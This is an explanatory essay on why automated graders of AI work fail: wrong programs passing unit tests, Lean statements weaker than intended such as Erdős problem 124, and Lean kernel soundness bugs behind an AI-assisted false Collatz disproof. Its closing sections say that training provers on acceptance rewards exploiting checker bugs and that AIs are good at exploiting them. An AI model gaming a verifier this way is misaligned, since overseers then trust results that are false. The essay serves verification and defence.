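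The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers normally revise a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what AI can do, and expects better instructions to fix many of the problems. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents may do considerably better. But developers can't assume that a test score equals the share of patches that maintainers would accept.

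### Drawing programs until one passes

Tests take little compute to run, so a developer can have a model write many programs and keep one that passes. As the opening section explained, generating more programs can't make one that passes more likely to be correct, so wrong programs that pass the tests limit accuracy. Stroebl and colleagues measured this limit by using HumanEval's original tests to choose programs and the EvalPlus tests to check whether they were correct. If they had used the original tests for both, every chosen program would have looked correct.

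Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Some weak models therefore could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, no matter how many programs they wrote. The wrong programs that passed were also worse written than the correct ones, and more often violated instructions about naming, comments and line length.

Iyengar repeated part of this analysis and found that wrong programs from stronger models passed the original tests more often, at rates from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier result, although it sounds like the opposite, because the two measure different things. Suppose each model writes 1,000 programs for equally hard tasks, the weak model is correct 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests accept every correct program.

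| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs, all accepted | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong programs | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong programs accepted | 13.5 (1.5%) | 31 (31%) |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 12% | 3% |

The strong model's mistakes are harder for the tests to catch, but it makes far fewer of them. If the weak model keeps trying until a program passes the tests, that program is right about 88% of the time. The strong model is right 90% of the time on its first attempt, without any tests. Allowing the weak model more attempts can't close this gap because it already tries until a program passes, but better tests could close it by rejecting more of the wrong programs.

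Some graders give a score instead of a pass or fail, so a developer can raise the score needed for acceptance. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out how much this can improve the accuracy of accepted answers. A stricter threshold accepts fewer answers, so finding one takes more attempts. With unlimited attempts, the result depends on the ratio of the grader's acceptance rate for right answers to its rate for wrong ones when the threshold is extremely strict. If 20% of the model's answers are right and this ratio is 4, the accuracy of accepted answers approaches 50%, by the arithmetic in the opening section. If the ratio is 36, it approaches 90%.

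Dorner and colleagues also proved that results from a few attempts generally can't predict results from many. With few attempts, the threshold has to be lenient, so accuracy depends on how well the grader recognises the worst answers, whereas with many it depends on whether right answers get the highest scores. Their experiments showed that two graders can do equally well with few attempts and then diverge as attempts increase. These experiments used mathematics questions and language models as graders, so they don't measure how much unit tests would gain.

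Iyengar points out that unit tests normally have no threshold to raise. The closest equivalent is to add harder tests, which helps if they reject a larger share of wrong programs than of right ones. Stopping at the first program that passes also makes sense. In simulations based on programming-contest problems, this gave the same success rate with 5–25% less of the budget, and using the saved budget on unsolved problems raised success by about half a percentage point.

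### The case for tests

Reading code is still not a good substitute for testing it. ChatGPT's program for finding the common elements of two lists looks right at first glance, and it includes a step that sorts them. To notice the error, a reader would have to remember that the next step can undo the sorting, but running the program on a suitable input would reveal it. People who read a patch also tend to look at the lines that changed, but a change can break code elsewhere that depends on those lines.

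Brand and Denain note that SWE-bench Verified runs only the tests in files that the developer's pull request changed. They cite a study in which running the whole test suite revealed further damage from some models' patches. Running the rest of a project's existing tests would catch more errors without requiring new tests.

Tests also make a grader's mistakes easier to find. When a patch fails a test, there is a record of the line that failed, so anyone who disagrees can check whether the issue called for what that line requires. OpenAI's engineers could identify the line that rejected patches without a function named `get_annotation`. A reader who rejects the same patch because it feels wrong may leave nothing so specific to check. When tests wrongly accept a patch, no line fails, but someone who suspects a mistake can write a new test and run it on every patch that passed, as Yu and colleagues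 did with 11,041 patches.

OpenAI says that agents can now inspect prompts, tests and patches at a scale that used to be impractical, and its agents identified most of the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. They were weakest at finding tests that check too little. Deliberately faulty patches help here, because each one that passes points to a missing test. People still have to decide whether the untested behaviour is part of the task. For future benchmarks, OpenAI wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for evaluating models, so that they can settle such questions before any model is graded.

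## Erdős problem 124: a valid proof of a weaker statement

A mathematical proof covers every case, unlike a set of unit tests. Apart from rare errors in the proof checker, described in the next section, a proof that the proof assistant Lean accepts is correct. But someone first has to write the claim in Lean's language, and this formal statement may differ from the claim people had in mind.

Here is a short theorem in Lean:

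```lean
theorem add_swap (a b : ℕ) : a + b = b + a := by
  omega
```

It reads as "For any natural numbers a and b, a plus b equals b plus a; the proof is by omega", where omega is a Lean tool that proves simple arithmetic facts. The formal statement is the part between the name `add_swap` and the sign `:=`, and the proof comes after that sign. The kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. If the writer had wanted a claim about multiplication and typed + by mistake, the kernel would still accept the proof.

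Google DeepMind maintains a public repository of such statements. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), it holds 7,559, including 1,642 open problems. In an open problem, the word `sorry` marks where a person or an AI system has to supply the proof.

### Two versions of one problem

Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved mathematical problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Problem 124 is about writing whole numbers as sums of powers. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the lists of powers are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on; 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on; and 1, 7, 49 and so on. Each number in each list may be used at most once. For example, 100 = 81 + 16 + 3.

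Erdős asked whether every sufficiently large whole number is such a sum, for any set of bases $d_1, \dots, d_r$ that are all at least 3 and satisfy

$$\frac{1}{d_1-1} + \frac{1}{d_2-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{d_r-1} \ge 1$$

The bases 3, 4 and 7 only just qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Erdős stated the problem in three papers but omitted a key hypothesis in two of them. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* gives both versions in Lean.

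| | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed powers of 3 | 1, 3, 9, 27, … | Only $3^k$ and higher, for a chosen $k$ of at least 1 |
| Extra condition on the bases | None | No factor common to all of them |
| Where it comes from | Erdős alone, in 1997 | A 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li |
| Status in May 2026 | Aristotle proved it in November 2025 | A conjecture |

The difference looks small in Lean. The easy version ends in `sumsOfDistinctPowers d 0`, and the hard one replaces the 0 with `k` and adds the conditions that `k` isn't zero and that the bases have no common factor. Without the condition on the bases, the hard version would be false. The bases 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 satisfy the inequality, but without the 1s every power is a multiple of 3, so no sum can equal 100.

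Allowing the 1s makes the problem easy. Put all the powers in one list in increasing order, which for 3, 4 and 7 begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. A known result, Brown's criterion, is that if each number in such a list is at most one more than the total of the numbers before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of numbers from the list. To apply it, take any number $x$ in the list. The powers of a base $d$ that are smaller than $x$ add up to at least $(x-1)/(d-1)$, by the usual formula for adding powers. Over all the bases, the total is at least

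$$(x-1)\left(\frac{1}{d_1-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{d_r-1}\right) \ge x-1$$

which is exactly what the criterion requires. This settles the easy version for every positive whole number, not only the large ones.

Without the 1s, each base contributes one less. With three bases, the same argument guarantees a total of only $x-4$, so there can be gaps. The list now begins 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and no selection from it adds up to 15. The hard version of the problem is to determine whether such gaps eventually stop, and the short argument doesn't settle this.

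### How mathematicians noticed

In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the formal statement of the easy version to Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic. Aristotle found a proof within hours and wrote it in Lean. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, announced this on a Lean forum and asked whether it was a big deal.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied 41 minutes later. He wrote that before anyone got excited, somebody who knew Erdős's problems should confirm that the formal statement was right, and somebody should check that the solution wasn't already in the literature. Bloom answered within three hours. He confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one source. But he explained that Aristotle had solved the easier of two versions, and that its proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one. He also doubted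 that anyone had thought seriously about the easy version, which he hadn't tried himself before putting it on his website.

Whether the Lean statement was wrong depends on what one compares it with. It matched a question that Erdős had published, but *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) calls it a misformalisation that went undetected until an AI found a trivial proof. Bloom suggested, as pure speculation, that Erdős might have been thinking of the hard version and written it down wrongly. The 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which Bloom took as weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it.

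*Formal Conjectures* sorts faulty statements into those where the Lean mistranslates clear English, those where the English omits details that Lean requires, and those where the English isn't what its author meant. If Bloom's speculation is right, problem 124 is mainly an example of faulty English. The Lean also contained an unintended extra condition, a minor translation fault that Aristotle's proof didn't rely on. Contributors have fixed 291 faulty statements in the repository, and at least 83% of the faults were in the translation, the kind that a careful comparison of the English and the Lean can catch. For problem 124, comparing the Lean with the 1997 text would have exposed the extra condition but not the missing one.

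### What an audit of five benchmarks found

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for faults in five benchmarks commonly used to test AI systems on proofs in Lean. They wrote programs that search formal statements for typical mistakes and ran them on 13 published versions of the benchmarks, which contain about 10,000 problems. The programs produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings, for example that a statement contains a division and the program couldn't prove the divisor is never zero. For 398 findings, a program also produced evidence Lean can check, such as numbers for which the theorem is false.

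These counts don't give an error rate, because many of the versions are copies of one another, so the same fault can count several times. Half of the 398 also come from one benchmark, ProverBench, which assumes something without proof in 199 places. A prover could cite these assumptions instead of proving what it needs.

#### A missing condition

Many theorems about vector spaces hold only in finite-dimensional ones, where a finite number of vectors can generate all the others. For example, if a linear map from such a space to itself never sends two different vectors to the same place, then it reaches every vector. This fails for the space of infinite sequences of numbers. Putting a 0 in front of each sequence keeps different sequences different, but never produces one that starts with 1. A formal statement of the theorem that omitted "finite-dimensional" would therefore be false, and nobody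 could prove it.

The benchmark ProofNet includes a textbook exercise whose Lean version omits this condition. The theorem is true without it, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues, who give this example, write that the condition is needed. The exercise asks for a subspace that shares only the zero vector with a linear map's null space (the vectors the map sends to zero) but that the map still sends onto its whole range. Any complement of the null space works, and complements exist in infinite dimensions too if one accepts the axiom of choice, which is among Lean's standard axioms. The Lean version is therefore a valid generalization of the exercise, but working out that the condition isn't needed is much harder than noticing that it's missing.

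The effect of omitting a condition also depends on what the condition restricts. If it restricts what is given, the theorem then has to cover more cases and becomes harder to prove or false. Omitting a condition on what the solver has to find makes the theorem easier to prove, as happened when the ban on 1s was left out of problem 124.

#### Hypotheses that can't all hold

A problem in the benchmark CombiBench involves the smallest period of a word, the smallest number of letters after which it repeats. For "ababab…" this is 2. An early Lean version expressed "smallest" by requiring that no number below the period is also a period. But 0 is below 2, and every word repeats after zero letters because each letter equals itself, so no word could meet the requirement.

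Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could derive one from these hypotheses and then conclude whatever the problem asked for. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, because no word satisfies the hypotheses and the theorem is therefore vacuously true. Requiring the smaller number to be at least 1 would remove this contradiction.

#### Subtraction and division in Lean

Subtraction and division in Lean must return a value for every input. The natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 there. It also defines 2/0 as 0. These conventions are harmless to someone who remembers them, but they can change what a familiar formula means.

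For ordinary numbers, subtracting $b$ from $a$ and adding it back gives $a$. This is false for Lean's natural numbers, where 2 − 3 is 0 and so 2 − 3 + 3 is 3. Lean's conventions can also make an impossible problem easy. No number $x$ ordinarily satisfies $1/x = 0$, but $x = 0$ does in Lean, which defines $1/0$ as 0. Possible division by zero accounts for 1,518 of the audit's findings, and subtraction of natural numbers for another 796. Division by zero does not arise in Problem 124, because every base $d$ is at least 3 and so $d-1$ is never zero.

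### How faulty statements change scores

A false statement lowers a prover's score because it has no valid proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had certified faults and tested two models on both versions. Neither model proved any of the originals, but one proved three of the corrected statements and the other proved two.

A statement that is too weak raises the score. The provers' pass rates fell when the researchers used a version of ProofNet in which people had repaired such statements.

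Suppose a benchmark has 80 sound problems, 10 impossible ones and 10 trivial ones. A model that can solve half of the sound problems gets 40 of them and the 10 trivial ones, so it scores 50%, as it would on a perfect benchmark. The errors cancel only at that level. They raise the score of a model that can solve 20% of the sound problems to 26%, and lower the score of one that can solve 90% to 82%.

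If a benchmark also accepts disproofs, as FrontierMath Erdős does, a missing condition can make an impossible task trivial, because a model may earn credit for a counterexample that the original problem excludes.

### What automatic detectors miss

A program that searches for unguarded divisions can't check whether a theorem expresses what someone meant. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore also gave language models the English and the Lean side by side and asked them to look for one type of error at a time. They tested this on 92 problems, chosen because they already knew the errors in them. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct, so a person would still have had to read through many false ones.

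The models were best at noticing when the Lean version left out something the English plainly mentioned, and much worse at noticing when every part was present but the meaning had changed. Newer models may do better, since the two tested are about a year old.

They also struggled with errors in the English. One ProverBench problem gives the general solution of $x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 4xy$ as $x + u\sqrt{3} = (2+\sqrt{3})^n$, where $u = y - 2x$, but $x$ and $u$ are swapped in the source. For example, the solution $x = 1$, $y = 4$ gives $u = 2$, and $1 + 2\sqrt{3}$ is not a power of $2 + \sqrt{3}$. Swapping them back gives $2 + \sqrt{3}$, which is. A perfect translation of the problem would therefore be false, and a reader would have to do the algebra to find out.

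### How people review statements now

Every statement in Google DeepMind's repository needs approval from a reviewer who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics. Contributors also write test statements, simple facts that should be provable if a new definition is right. For example, testing the definition of "period" by proving that "ababab…" has smallest period 2 would have exposed the fault in CombiBench.

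AI provers regularly try to prove and disprove the statements, and *Formal Conjectures* reports that people who inspect the results mainly find misformalisations. An unexpectedly easy proof is therefore a reason to reread the statement, as it was for problem 124. But rereading after easy proofs finds only faults that make a statement easy to settle. If a faulty statement is about as hard as the correct one, provers will fail on it too.

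These methods don't catch every unfaithful statement. A later audit of 100 statements from the repository found at least 14. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the originals, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended. Most of the 100 were solved problems or simple tests, so the rate may differ for open problems.

Settling the statement before anyone tries to prove it prevents another kind of error. Rute (2025) recommends "challenge files", which contain the theorem without a proof and give everyone the same statement to prove. A program called Comparator can then check that a submitted proof leaves the statement and its underlying definitions unchanged. Rute warns that the statement in a challenge file could itself be misformalised.

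FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, combines fixed statements with an expert's judgement of what the problems mean. Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 statements from Google DeepMind's repository. Where it had several versions of a problem, Bloom picked the most representative one. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom checked each against the original problem. If Erdős's question was unclear, Bloom chose the reading that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest one. This should prevent a repeat of problem 124, but it makes the benchmark depend on one person's judgement of what a problem is about.

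Whether a statement is true can depend on how one word is defined. In problem 741, that word is "density", the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. As one counts higher, this share may settle on one value or keep fluctuating, so "density" can mean the settled value, the highest long-run value or the lowest. An AI agent disproved the version with the settled value and proved the version with the highest, while the version with the lowest stayed open. Anyone who reports that an AI "solved problem 741" therefore has to specify the version.

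On FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures within a budget of $300 each, and four other models resolved none. By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17. Bloom had settled the wording in advance, so nobody could choose an easier version afterwards.

### The statements behind two famous results

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute set in 2000, is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The official description lists four alternatives, and proving any one of them settles the problem. Under A and B, a fluid with no outside force always flows smoothly, either in unlimited space or in a pattern that repeats in every direction. Under C and D, the flow can break down in these two settings, and a smooth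 outside force is allowed.

In September 2026 an internal OpenAI system proved C and D. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the fluid starts at rest and that a smooth force acts on it. GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified the proof in Lean in 17 hours. A reader commenting on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) pointed out that a mistake in the statement was more likely than a bug in Lean.

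People had made that mistake before with the same equations. Morrison (2025) criticised a statement in a separate project to formalise all the Millennium problems. The statement was that, for a given starting flow, either a smooth solution exists or the flow breaks down, which is close to "it either rains or it doesn't". According to the change log of *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, the maintainers closed a different loophole in April 2026, removed an "or" of this kind in June, and had to remove it again when it came back in July. They now keep proofs that exploit old faults and check that these proofs fail on the corrected statement.

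OpenAI used Google DeepMind's statement instead. *Formal Conjectures* confirms that the company changed only the file's imports, attributes, namespace and notation, which doesn't alter the mathematics. The people who wrote the statement therefore weren't the ones trying to prove it, and a reader can compare the two files line by line. Earlier statements from the repository were also used to confirm two other major results of 2026, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Hopf problem.

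Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description and was therefore an authority on what its English meant, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled to see the problem solved. The proof doesn't determine whether a fluid can break down without an outside force, because statements A and C could both be true. But a proof of C counts as a solution to the official problem, and OpenAI mentioned the force in its announcement, so it was clear from the start which version the system had proved.

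In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing exotic spheres, and the main result also has a proof in Lean. An exotic sphere matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, so the statement to check is short, but it depends on the definitions of both kinds of matching. If the definition of smooth matching also required distances to stay the same, even an egg-shaped surface would count as exotic, because it can't become round without stretching. A reader has to trace such definitions back to Lean's standard library or check them one by one.

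### Programs that meet the wrong specification

Lean can also check proofs about software. Here the formal statement is a specification, which describes precisely what a program must do. The proof shows that the program does it for every input. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) estimates that formalising OpenAI's 166-page paper by hand would have taken about 130,000 hours of work. He expects easily produced proofs to be useful well beyond mathematics, for example to verify security policies or critical algorithms.

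Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers but specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. Requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input would rule that program out. The specification must also require each number to occur as often as it does in the input. Otherwise, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and still have a valid proof of correctness.

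Specifications for real software are much longer. The team that verified seL4, the core of an operating system, had to revise its specification many times to make it match the intended behaviour, according to Ammanamanchi and colleagues. A whole field of experts may know what a mathematical conjecture should mean, but often only a program's users know what they want from it, and they may not be able to read the specification.

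A reader of Cook's post made the same point, adding that the specification is also easier to revise when proofs take less work. Cook gives the example of a proof that a smart contract, a program that makes payments automatically, can never owe more than a certain amount. A contract that never pays anyone would meet this specification. An AI system could look for useless programs like this one and prove that they meet the specification. The specification's author could then add the missing requirements before anyone relies on the real contract.

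## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted

In July 2026, Lean accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture because of a bug in its kernel. The proof it had accepted for Erdős problem 124 was valid, and the argument there was about the statement.

The proof was about the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a procedure that takes any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, then repeats this with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture, which was unsolved at the time, is that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

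To disprove the conjecture, someone would have to show that some positive number never reaches 1, either because it keeps growing or because it enters a loop. Negative numbers have such loops, for example −5, −14, −7, −20, −10 and back to −5. Anyone could check a loop of positive numbers with a calculator. A claim that a number grows forever would need a proof, and a proof assistant would be very useful for checking it.

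### How the kernel checks a proof

People rarely write out every step of a Lean proof. They call tools such as omega, or have an AI system write the proof. Lean turns the result into a long expression in which every step rests on an axiom, a definition or an earlier theorem, and its kernel checks this expression.

Suppose a proof takes an earlier theorem, that the square of any even number is even, and applies it to 6. The kernel checks that the proof has also established that 6 is even, then accepts that 36 is even. If the proof had established only that 8 is even, the kernel would reject the step. The check is the same whoever or whatever wrote the step, so a bug in the omega tactic can produce a proof that the kernel rejects, but it can't produce a false theorem as long as the kernel works. A fault that lets a proof assistant accept a proof of a false statement is called a soundness bug.

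The kernel doesn't check whether a proof's assumptions are reasonable. Someone could declare as an axiom that the Collatz conjecture is false and then "disprove" it in one line, and the kernel would rightly accept this because the conclusion follows from the axiom. Lean therefore has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* tells readers to check that the list contains only three standard axioms. A gap marked `sorry` also appears in this list, even if it is in another theorem that the proof relies on.

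### The disproof and the fix

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Brossard (2026) reports in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that the list of axioms was also clean.

Kumar seems to have known that the disproof relied on a bug in Lean. He co-wrote Candle, a formally verified proof checker that his new company uses. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* has two authors, one of whom writes that Kumar used the bug "cheekily" as part of the company's launch.

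On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan cut the disproof down to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later, and a corrected version came out the same day. The short proof showed that the problem had nothing to do with the Collatz conjecture. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the same bug could have "proved" that the conjecture is true. Brossard used it to prove that 0 = 1, again with a clean list of axioms.

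Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, then wrote an account of the bug, and skybrian posted long excerpts from it in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The kernel had failed to check one part of a complicated kind of definition. Lean's logic forbids the definition that the disproof used, so this was an implementation error. A flaw in the logic would have been much worse, because every correctly written kernel would accept the contradiction and the developers would have to change the rules, perhaps losing theorems that depend on them.

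### Why a second kernel accepted it

Lean stores its proofs, so a different program can recheck them. One is nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language. In March 2026 de Moura had argued that getting a false proof past several kernels at once is much harder than getting it past one. A June presentation from Lean (2026) adds that comparing independent kernels exposes bugs that no single kernel would catch.

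But the disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda. That version checked the part that Lean's kernel had skipped, but an unrelated bug made it wrongly accept what the disproof had put there. Jeremy Chen had already reported this bug, and the current version of nanoda no longer had it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggests that both bugs were discovered at about the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

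De Moura concludes that independent kernels still work, since the disproof needed two distinct bugs, but that people have to keep them up to date. This is true, but his argument is stronger for accidental errors than for deliberate ones. If two kernels each wrongly accepted one invalid proof in a thousand and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in a million. But someone who wants to fool both can look for a bug in each kernel separately and then write one proof that uses both bugs. That takes two searches and some work to combine the results, far less than a thousand times the effort of fooling one kernel.

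Extra kernels still help against a deliberate attempt, because one kernel without a usable bug is enough to stop the proof. How much they help depends on how different the kernels are. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's own kernel because its author had carried over that part of the design. Kernels can also share a mistake without sharing code, as in the August bug described below.

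### How much belongs in the kernel

Lawrence Paulson, who co-created the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a different lesson. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, he asks whether Lean's kernel does too much. He says he isn't gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

The Collatz bug was in the code for inductive types, which are types defined by how their members are built. For example, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. Definitions can also be nested, such as a tree defined as a node with a list of smaller trees. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types, including nested ones, and generates an induction principle for each one. In Isabelle, tools outside the kernel build such types from a much simpler logic, and the kernel checks the construction like any other proof. A mistake in those tools normally leads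 to a failed proof instead of a false theorem. The kernel of HOL Light, a related system, has about 500 lines of code.

Lean's larger kernel can run calculations directly, so a proof doesn't need a separate step for every line of arithmetic. Lean also keeps complete proofs, while systems like HOL Light normally keep only the finished theorem. Other kernels can check Lean's proofs, so de Moura's design makes an existing bug easier to catch, although Paulson's makes bugs less likely in the first place.

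Paulson's criticism fits the Collatz bug well, but it fits some of the other recent bugs less well.

### Other faults in Lean

Six days before the Collatz bug became public, Lean's developers fixed another bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*. More bugs followed in August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* and *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* describe three further ways to prove a contradiction, all reported by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI after using the company's internal models.

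| Fixed in 2026 | Where the fault was | Which other checks would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| July 22 | Kernel, in a check on stored values | Comparator, described below |
| July 28 (Collatz) | Kernel, in nested inductive types | An up-to-date nanoda, but not lean4lean |
| August 21 | Kernel, in how it remembered earlier comparisons | nanoda |
| August 21 | Kernel, in how it recognised propositions | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
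| August 21 | Memory management in the software that runs Lean | Any kernel that doesn't use that software |

Moving inductive types out of the kernel would have prevented the Collatz bug. It might also have blocked the first August bug, since the known exploits used that bug to create a faulty induction principle. It wouldn't have helped with the memory fault, which lies below the level of logic and could affect a very small kernel too. Breitner has since written a checker that translates inductive types into simpler ones, which is close to what Paulson wants. The checker catches both known exploits of the first August bug.

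The second August bug is the biggest problem for de Moura's argument. In July, it took two different bugs to get past Lean's kernel and nanoda, but this time both accepted the same invalid proof because they contained the same error. Iyengar found that model judges also tended to accept the same wrong answers as one another.

Faults outside the kernel can also produce false successes. In 2025, three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI prover, were found to depend on a bug in `apply?`, a Lean tool that searches the library for a theorem that fits. The proofs were incomplete, but Lean showed no error. Jason Rute wrote on the Lean forum that anyone who had listed the axioms, or tried to use the theorems in another proof, would have noticed the problem. He added that lean4checker, a program that runs stored proofs through the kernel again, didn't catch it. Kevin Buzzard pointed out that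 the proofs would not have been accepted into Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, because its automatic checks reject any file in which a tool like this leaves a message.

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that it came from a fault in a function that extracts parts of a text. Trail of Bits found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code. For certain extreme inputs, the function's definition in Lean and its compiled version gave different results. Lean can run compiled code to speed up a long calculation and accept the result without checking it, so the two results together produced a contradiction.

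The editor displayed the marks that normally mean a theorem is proved, but the list of axioms included an extra one beside the three standard ones, because Lean adds an axiom for every result it takes from compiled code. The list therefore exposes the fault that Trail of Bits found, and it would have exposed the DeepSeek proofs. It did not expose the Collatz disproof, because a step that the kernel itself wrongly accepts adds no axiom to the list.

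### Checking a proof from an untrusted source

Lean's manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones that exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. This makes sense because training a model to get proofs accepted rewards it for exploiting any bug it can find, whether or not anyone intended that.

For such proofs the manual recommends Comparator, the program mentioned in the previous section. It works as follows.

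1. Someone trustworthy writes the challenge file, with `sorry` in place of the proof.
2. The person or AI system that claims to have a proof submits a second file with the same theorem and the proof filled in.
3. Comparator builds the second file in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which hostile code can't reach the rest of the computer.
4. It exports the finished proof as plain data and takes this out of the sandbox. From then on, none of the submitted code can run.
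5. It checks that the theorem and every definition it depends on are the same in both files, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
6. It passes the proof to Lean's kernel or, in a stricter mode, to several kernels that different people wrote, and all of them have to accept it.

Much of this resembles a wish list that Rute posted in May 2025, after the DeepSeek proofs. He wanted a checker that worked on exported proofs and kept its own record of the axioms, because the command that lists them could have bugs too.

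The fourth step is why the bug that Hulin found didn't affect Comparator. To exploit that bug, hostile code had to run in the same process as the kernel. The Collatz disproof was harder to stop because the invalid part was in the proof itself and remained after the export. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, the disproof could pass Comparator when Comparator used only Lean's kernel. It could also have passed both kernels if the second was the old version of nanoda.

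Even the strict mode depends on the sandbox holding, Comparator's own code being correct, and the challenge file expressing what people meant. The manual also assumes that no single bug affects all the kernels. After the Collatz disproof, that assumption looks slightly too weak, because a false proof could also pass every kernel by exploiting a different bug in each.

### Testing the kernels

Anyone can write a kernel and enter it in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs every entry on the same tests. In late November 2026 it listed 36 kernels, and the tests included 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The site ranks kernels first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject and how fast they run.

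Lean's own kernel and the current nanoda reject all 97 invalid proofs. Nine of the 36 checkers accept at least one. Six of those nine accept the same one, which involves nested types, so mistakes cluster in the difficult parts of the logic. Several of the 36 checkers are also versions of one another, so the group is less varied than its size suggests.

A kernel that passes every test may still have bugs. Like unit tests, the invalid proofs can only reveal the kinds of errors somebody has thought of. But once someone finds a soundness bug, the Arena can add a test for it that applies to every kernel, including future ones.

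Kernels can also be too strict. The checker lean4lean makes no mistakes on the invalid proofs in its tests, but it rejects seven of the 150 valid ones, including a very large proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. Anyone who required all the kernels to agree would have rejected that proof. Requiring a second grader's approval usually has this drawback, but it is minor here because a developer can find the exact step on which two kernels disagree and work out which kernel is wrong.

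Sometimes neither is wrong. Thirty of the Arena's tests have no expected result, because it isn't settled whether a kernel should accept them. In January 2026 Breitner wrote that he expected more cases in which nobody could tell whether some behaviour of the official kernel was part of the rules or a choice by its programmers. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, one author wishes that Lean had a complete mathematical description of its logic, so that the rules weren't simply whatever the kernel accepts. Without one, the official kernel is partly judged against its own behaviour.

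Such a description would also clarify what it means to verify a kernel. Lean now comes with two kernels that the manual calls verified. A proof that a kernel is correct still needs a formal statement of what "correct" means, and that statement can be wrong in the same ways as any other formal statement.

### Ordinary proofs and AI-written ones

These bugs give little reason to doubt the theorems that mathematicians had already proved in Lean. According to the release notes, all three August bugs need deliberately constructed input and don't matter to people who check only their own code. The Collatz bug was similar. Ordinary Lean code passes through an earlier check that catches the bad definition, so Kumar's proof had to send the definition directly to the kernel, which a mathematician is very unlikely to do by accident.

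One partial exception involves GMP, the library Lean uses for arithmetic with very large numbers. Older versions of GMP have bugs that can make Lean accept wrong results in rare cases, and Lean's Linux releases used one of these versions until August. An ordinary proof could in principle run into such a bug by chance, although a kernel with its own arithmetic would catch the error.

Anyone can also easily check whether a bug affected an old proof by running the proof through the corrected kernel. Lean's kernel needs about 34 minutes of computing time to check all of Mathlib, and the fastest checker in the Arena needs about one minute. A proof that passes needs no further checking unless someone finds another bug. By contrast, when someone finds a bad question in a physics benchmark, an expert may have to spend a day solving it again.

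AI-written proofs deserve more suspicion. De Moura said of the Collatz disproof, "This is going to keep happening", and added that AIs are very good at exploiting kernel bugs. Models can also find a fault by accident, without trying to deceive, as DeepSeek's prover may have done.

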